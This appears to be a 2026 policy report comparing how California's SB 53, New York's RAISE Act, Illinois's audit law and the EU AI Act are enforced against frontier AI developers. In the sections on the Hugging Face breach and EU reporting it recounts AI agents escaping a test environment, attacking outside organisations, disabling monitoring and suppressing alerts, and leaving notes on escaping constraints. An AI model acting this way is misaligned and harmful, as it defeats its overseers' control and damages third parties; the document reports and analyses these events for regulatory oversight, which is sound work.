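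The state also depends financially on the companies it is supposed to regulate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI. Budget projections suggest that this money helped turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, so the dependence has not stopped enforcement, but it could make lawmakers reluctant to pass stricter duties.

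If investors lost faith in AI, developers could look for savings in safety work at the same time as falling tax revenue left California's General Fund with less to spend on the people checking that work. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned in August that state revenue can miss forecasts by a wide margin even a year ahead, especially when it is growing or shrinking fast. The state budget is balanced until mid-2028, but officials expect deficits after that.

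### The public computing cluster

SB 53 also proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for AI research. It would have given universities and others some of the computing power that only large companies can afford, which might have allowed more independent experts to test the companies' models. The law set up a consortium to plan the cluster and set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for a report.

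But this part of the act takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and no such appropriation appears among the changes in the June budget deal. Unless the money is elsewhere in the budget, the consortium has no legal duty to start work, and nobody has broken the law by failing to plan the cluster. The duties on developers don't depend on an appropriation, so they would remain in force even if California cut every post that enforces them.

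### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated at launch as having "High" hacking abilities, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release (Fortune, 2026).

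OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project's case then depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that kind of autonomy, which the framework leaves OpenAI to judge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which gives the case some support. But a model can work through a long programming task under supervision and still fall short of the level of independence OpenAI had in mind. The system card also says that the model did not reach the High level for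 improving AI systems.

The dispute shows a problem with fining a company for breaking rules it wrote. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking a rule that a reasonable person could have read differently, which would favour OpenAI. OpenAI wrote the rule and would pay the penalty, so a court would have to choose between these principles. SB 53's ban on misleading statements wouldn't settle the matter, because it exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

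The timing of OpenAI's clarification also matters, because OpenAI explained the rule in a document published with the model that was supposed to comply with it. OpenAI did nothing wrong if the document only restated how staff already understood the framework. But if staff had treated the safeguards as compulsory until those safeguards threatened to delay the release, the explanation would look more like a change to the framework. Emails and drafts from January 2026 could show which it was, and the Attorney General has the power to demand them. There is no public sign that he has done so, or that he has rejected the complaint.

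### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. This seems at first like the kind of event an incident-reporting law is for. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

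Yet SB 53 may not have required a report, because it recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

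Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, which rules out the first and third categories. The second also seems not to apply, because the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer can therefore lose control of a model that then commits a serious cyberattack and have no duty to report it under the loss-of-control category.

The remaining ground is deception. The exemption for tests may not help OpenAI here, because it was testing hacking abilities, and such a test is not obviously designed to provoke deception of the company running it. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just finding a hole in its defences, and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI describing the attack as a "warning shot", which would help the state with the second point.

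A later event fits the definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were doing ordinary work rather than being tested. If they hid what they were doing, OpenAI probably had to tell the state within 15 days, unless it could argue that the episode revealed no greater risk of catastrophe.

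There appears to be no public information on whether OpenAI filed a report about either event. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to get them. There are good reasons to keep the reports confidential, since one might describe a weakness that hackers could exploit. But outsiders can't tell whether a company filed a report, much as applicants in New York City couldn't tell which employers had to publish an audit.

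OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. If it had discovered the breach that day, a report would have been due by 5 August. The deadline runs from discovery, which gives developers less incentive to monitor carefully, because a developer that discovers incidents late, or never, gets more time than a careful one. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they identify incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for detecting them.

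Assessing internal use, as the law requires, might have revealed the danger earlier. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't know whether OpenAI's contained any sign of the problem. The office has two new staff positions for SB 53 and no power to fine anyone.

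### What the state did

State officials responded fairly quickly, though not through SB 53. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, warning that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), drew on press reports of earlier warning signs. One agent had reportedly left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had reportedly been disconnected.

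Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. The announcement mentioned new laws on companion chatbots and AI toys by number, but not SB 53.

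Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes Bonta's point that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

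OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's lawyers, however, say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, also reports Bonta's complaint that details of dozens of other incidents were missing. If that is accurate, SB 53's reporting system had not given the state clear information about what was going wrong at OpenAI. The company may still have met its reporting duties,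 because most of the 80 events could fall outside the law's four categories.

### Why an older law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits almost any kind of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. It has advantages for Bonta over SB 53, because he doesn't need to show that the breach met the definition of a critical safety incident or work out what an ambiguous framework required. He can also ask for more than a penalty, and according to the Associated Press, he wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Under public nuisance law, a court can order a business to end a danger to the public. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. SB 53 would let Bonta fine a developer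 for breaking a promise to do these things, but it doesn't require the developer to make the promise.

The penalties look small by comparison. Engadget puts them at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, OpenAI would owe at least $200,000. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost up to $80 million, about what the hypothetical developer in the deterrence example saved by skipping one test.

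But courts can count violations of the older law in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications as violations. If the court found that OpenAI had deceived its users and counted each misleading message that reached them, the total could exceed any penalties likely under SB 53. The state's half of any penalty would go into the Unfair Competition Law Fund and could pay for later cases.

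Bonta could still, in principle, use a violation of SB 53 to support his case, because a business practice is unlawful under the older statute if it breaks another law. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies are part of the framework that OpenAI published for SB 53, the same facts could lead to penalties under both laws.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents that combines the details so that no company can be identified. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower complaints. If the first report shows no incidents for 2026, this would suggest OpenAI reported neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the disabling of its monitors. Lawmakers would then have good reason to ask whether the company broke the law or the law's definition of an incident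 was too narrow.

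## Fees and outside audits: New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

California pays for enforcing SB 53 with tax money, and its officials learn about a developer's safety work mostly from the developer. Other laws are meant to fix one or both weaknesses. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them. Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor every year, and California has begun to regulate the auditors. None of these laws has an enforcement record yet, because the New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027 and the first required audits come a year later. The best evidence on fees and audits therefore comes from older industries.

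### New York's RAISE Act after the amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version stays close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

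The amendment also cut the maximum penalties in the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for each later one. Even the original penalties were well below the $77 million that the hypothetical developer in the deterrence example would save by skipping one test. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

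New York is stricter than California about reporting. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. Large developers must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer can set another schedule itself.

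But New York copied California's four categories of critical safety incident, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not have counted there either. New York could correct this more easily than California, because the act's oversight office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps order developers to report a serious loss of control in which nobody was hurt.

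### Charging the developers

The overseer is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer from an AI security company, would be its deputy director. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join DIGIT within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

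In November the state opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Each must name its main owners and its contacts for official inquiries. DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers, so anyone can see which companies are missing. DIGIT will also know which companies its law covers, a handful of very large ones, whereas New York City's consumer department never knew which employers its hiring law covered.

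Large developers must also pay the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, which the department will assess "in pro rata shares". The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. The act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or the number of developers, so the department will have to decide.

The fees will probably be small. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state budget for the act at $10.4 million. That figure is unconfirmed, and would be nearly four times what California spends on SB 53. If five developers split it equally, each would pay about $2.1 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a company with half the group's revenue would pay $5.2 million. The hypothetical developer earns that much in a little more than an hour.

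The act only partly protects the fee money from being diverted. It limits what the department can charge for, so developers would have grounds to object if it billed them for unrelated work. But it doesn't name a fund to hold the money or forbid the legislature to move it. New York's constitution also requires the legislature to approve any spending from state funds, so the legislature could still prevent the office from hiring. The stronger protection is that cutting the office's spending would save taxpayers almost nothing, because the charge to developers falls when the office's costs fall.

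The fee may not pay for the lawyers who enforce the act. DIGIT receives the reports, but the Attorney General has to take a developer to court, and it is unclear whether her costs count as part of administering the act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Unless the department counts the unit's work as an administrative cost, James will have to fund it from her ordinary budget, and New York could have secure funding for reading the reports but not for acting on them.

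The penalty for not registering is also weak. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), DIGIT can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and recover any unpaid assessment. The act also bars the developer from operating its models in New York, and a court order enforcing that ban would cost it far more than the fine. But it is unclear when the state would seek such an order. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a spokesperson declined to say in detail how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

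### What happened when drug companies paid for drug review

In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug makers to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines for its decisions. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (General Accounting Office, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In recent years fees have paid for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

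Congress also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress's own funding for drug review stays above a set minimum, so that the fees don't replace that funding.

Drug companies gained influence mainly through the terms attached to the fees they pay the FDA. The agency's power to charge these fees expires every five years, and before each renewal it negotiates its performance goals with the companies. For the first ten years, it could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs, which the companies wanted done faster, but not on monitoring drugs for harm after approval.

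The deadlines may have harmed safety. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials had disputed an earlier version of this analysis, arguing that its data contained errors. Difficult drugs may also take reviewers right up to the deadline to assess, which could explain part of the pattern. The finding is still a reason to be wary of letting companies pay for a promise of faster review.

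New York's assessment carries less of this danger. It has no expiry date, so developers can't bargain over its renewal, and they get no deadline in return for paying. Drug companies wanted their regulator to have enough reviewers, but AI developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so a larger staff brings them no commercial benefit. Every new examiner also adds to their bills, which gives them a reason to lobby for a small office.

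### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Large developers will also pay fees to cover the act's cost, The X Radio reported when the bill reached Pritzker.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
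|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers charged for oversight | no | yes | yes |
| Outside audit | voluntary | voluntary | compulsory every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | yes | no | yes |

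Illinois's audit duty applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's safety framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The act also has detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

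The act also covers the auditor's access and how long records must be kept, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Legislators settled some of these rules after hearing concerns from Anthropic, which will have to be audited, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. They clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include, and added protections for confidential information. The public will see the results, but perhaps not all the evidence behind them.

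A bad report doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties and would have to decide whether to bring a case. But the report could supply the kind of evidence that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had to subpoena from OpenAI, and so show an office with few technical experts where to look.

An audit makes a penalty more likely, but even if a $3 million fine were certain, it would be much less than the hypothetical developer saves by skipping its test. Most of the deterrent would have to come from other losses, such as customers who leave after reading a bad report or investors who ask why the company ignored its own rules, so publishing the report may matter more than the fine.

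The main weakness of the safety frameworks, that developers write them, also weakens the audit. Suppose one company promises ten tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. Only the first has broken its framework, even if the second released the more dangerous model. An auditor who only checks compliance would have to report this result, and the second company could advertise it, which would give companies another reason to promise less.

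### California's register of auditors

California has so far focused on the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, and neither requires any company to have an audit. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, AB 1405 sets up a register for anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering.

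A registered auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited matter at the company within the past 12 months. The audit report must state whether the company followed its own safety standards, describe any deficiencies and how to fix them, and explain the limits of the audit. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. If it breaks the rules, the state's Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

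The legislature probably meant the independence rule to cover only interests beyond the audit fee itself, because almost no ordinary audit would be lawful if the rule covered an auditor's interest in pleasing a paying client. But regulators will have to decide whether an auditor that earns half its income from one developer is independent enough, since it would have far more to lose if that client left than an auditor with fifty clients would.

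SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. They must report each year on their methods, their governance and any funding that bears on their independence. A developer that commissions an audit under the law gets a modest legal benefit if someone sues it over harm caused by its model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

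This seems a reasonable compromise, since a developer that paid for a serious check has probably taken more care than one that didn't. But if courts give weight to the mere existence of an audit, as Edelman found they did with employers' compliance structures, developers will look for the cheapest one that qualifies. A developer that expects a bad result can also skip the audit. There is some reason to expect this, because several employers paid for bias audits under New York City's hiring law and then declined to post them.

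On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor register during that year. The order also required the agency to give the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices, on having them check safety frameworks and on a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. The recommendations also had to cover extending incident reports to loss-of-control events, which could close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in SB 53.

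### Who chooses the auditor

Independence rules matter less if a company can replace an auditor who reports bad news. The best test of this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

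The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the experiment's 473 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the existing one, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

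Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they picked numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

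Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payments and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

In Illinois the developer will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat's existing system did. California's rules restrict who may audit a company but still let the company choose. AI auditors could face more pressure than Gujarat's did, because there are only a few large frontier developers and losing one as a client would mean losing much of the market. US aviation regulators have gone further and let manufacturers' own employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft.

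Illinois could adopt the Gujarat design fairly cheaply. It already plans to collect fees from large developers, so it could use those fees to pay the auditors, assign them itself and send a second team to repeat part of each audit. With few qualified auditors, the state would struggle to make assignments truly random, but it could still prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor for a critical report.

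An AI version of Gujarat's audit system would probably work less well than the original. Two teams can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but they may honestly disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate. Repeat checks would work best on narrower points, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release and whether the same model gives the same result when tested again. Gujarat's worst polluters also had good reason to fear an honest audit, because the regulator could close a plant or have its electricity and water cut off, a much greater threat than a $3 million fine for an AI developer.

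Auditors also need time and access, because even an honest auditor can approve a bad system if they see only what the company selects. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack got limited information from the company and only a few days for their review.

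New York is also building a source of expertise that developers don't hire. In November Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, a state university, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. It could give DIGIT technical staff that the office can't easily recruit itself, provided none of the donors has a stake in the companies under review.

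At the end of October, two New York legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, proposed a stronger bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they haven't sold anything yet. Examiners could lose their license for a dishonest report, but licensing protects an honest examiner only if the developer can't switch to a more agreeable one the following year.

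The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous work or restrict a model's release in New York. A court order that delayed a release for a month would deter developers far more than the current fine.

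## The EU AI Act: new powers and a small enforcement team

The European Union already has some of the powers that the sponsors of RAISE Act 2.0 want for New York. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's records, appoint experts to examine a model, take the model off the European market and impose a fine that rises with the company's turnover. Its AI Office in Brussels does this work. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent developers formal requests for information but had not publicly used any of its stronger powers.

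### What model providers must do

The act's duties apply to "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build products on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds safety duties for the most capable models, which the act describes as having "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act,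 putting AI models under the microscope* lists the harms that concern the Commission, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office will supervise models released before that date only from August 2027, according to dpa's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). Few of today's most capable models are old enough for this later date to apply.

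The first year gives some idea of what companies do when they have a legal duty but no enforcer. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that, as of January 2026, the leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates. By August, more than 30 companies had still not published a detailed summary. Some of them may not have broken the law, because they may offer only older models. Publishing a summary is one of the act's cheaper duties, yet many companies apparently saw no hurry to do it.

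### The code of practice

The AI Act's requirement to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is vague. The voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X, part of the same company as xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Both must still show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55.

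The code brings the EU closer than California to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, as developers do under SB 53, but under common commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved. A single company can't loosen those commitments. It could withdraw its signature, but it would lose the "increased trust" the Commission has promised signatories and still have to meet the act's duties.

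### From a request to a fine

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

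The Commission can impose the fine if the provider broke the act intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies if a provider ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. Otherwise, the provider could learn which tests they ran and prepare its next model for them.

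The Commission chooses the outside experts. Before appointing one, it looks at any contracts the expert had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it can't dismiss one for reporting unfavorable findings. This avoids the main weakness of Illinois's audits, in which the developer hires the auditor.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to decide, and this period restarts whenever it takes a step such as requesting documents. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends in court.

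The Commission can also act quickly. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. For this it needs only a provisional finding that the provider broke the act.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, in two groups. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes the first group as covering safety: how providers secure their models, how they use outside evaluators and how they monitor models on the market. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The office asked them for the summary and an explanation of how they comply with copyright rules.

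The Commission did not name the providers that received its safety requests. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some providers did not get one because the office had already learned enough from them in earlier talks, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

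The Mondaq article dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers and quotes the title of the requests, and because 29 August was a Saturday, when a government office would be less likely to send formal letters.

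The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer, but it must answer a request the Commission makes by formal decision. The AI Act now draws the same distinction for some AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. If the distinction also applied to models, companies could have ignored the letters.

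It probably doesn't apply to models. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text of the rule on requests to model providers, doesn't distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to. A provider could still argue that the familiar title led it to think a reply was optional, and no court has settled the point. A formal decision would remove the doubt, but the company could usually challenge it in court straight away, which may be one reason to start with a letter.

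In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their agents had made on outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU.

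Several news outlets called this an investigation, but in December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. No proceeding, order or fine against a model provider had become public by then.

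### Does the act cover a model under test?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on when the act begins to apply to a model. Its duties concern models on the EU market, and it exempts research, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said that they do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example.

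The official's view makes sense as policy, since a company shouldn't be exempt from the law because its product caused harm before anyone could buy it. But the Act's text supports this view less clearly, because a model that breaks out of a test hasn't been offered to customers. A safer argument for the Commission may be that a provider planning to sell a model in the EU has to assess its risks during development, and that an escape shows the provider assessed them poorly. Bloomberg's sources described the possible cases similarly, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

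OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. Courts are wary of retroactive penalties, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it fined OpenAI for a failing that continued into August or for a misleading answer to its October request.

### What OpenAI had to report

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from a legal research institute, explains why it is unclear whether this covered the Hugging Face breach. The act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

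- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm to property could plausibly fit, and lawyers tend to take "property" here to mean physical objects. The agents stole data and damaged nothing physical, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

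The definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that controls a machine. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but kept the old definition. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model as serious incidents. The code of practice has a similar rule and gives signatories five days to send a first report. Neither document binds the courts, but OpenAI signed the code, and the Commission has told companies that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

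LawAI argues that this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines list a model copying itself out of a secure environment as an example of a breach. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model to the public on 9 July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's part could have triggered a duty to report the whole incident, since a model need only contribute indirectly.

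OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. But Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI told the AI Office after the blog post appeared.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The company hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It may have decided that the act didn't require it to report either incident, and the definition reasonably supports that reading. The European rule is still broader than California's, which in most cases requires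 a death or an injury. But in both places the developer first decides whether an event counts, so the regulator may never learn of the events the developer leaves out.

The AI Office can also get information through separate channels it has opened for whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and firms that build products on a provider's model. These firms may be especially useful sources because they test the model for their own purposes and lose money when its documentation is wrong. However, they would have known little about the attack on Hugging Face, because it started inside OpenAI.

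### How many people enforce the act

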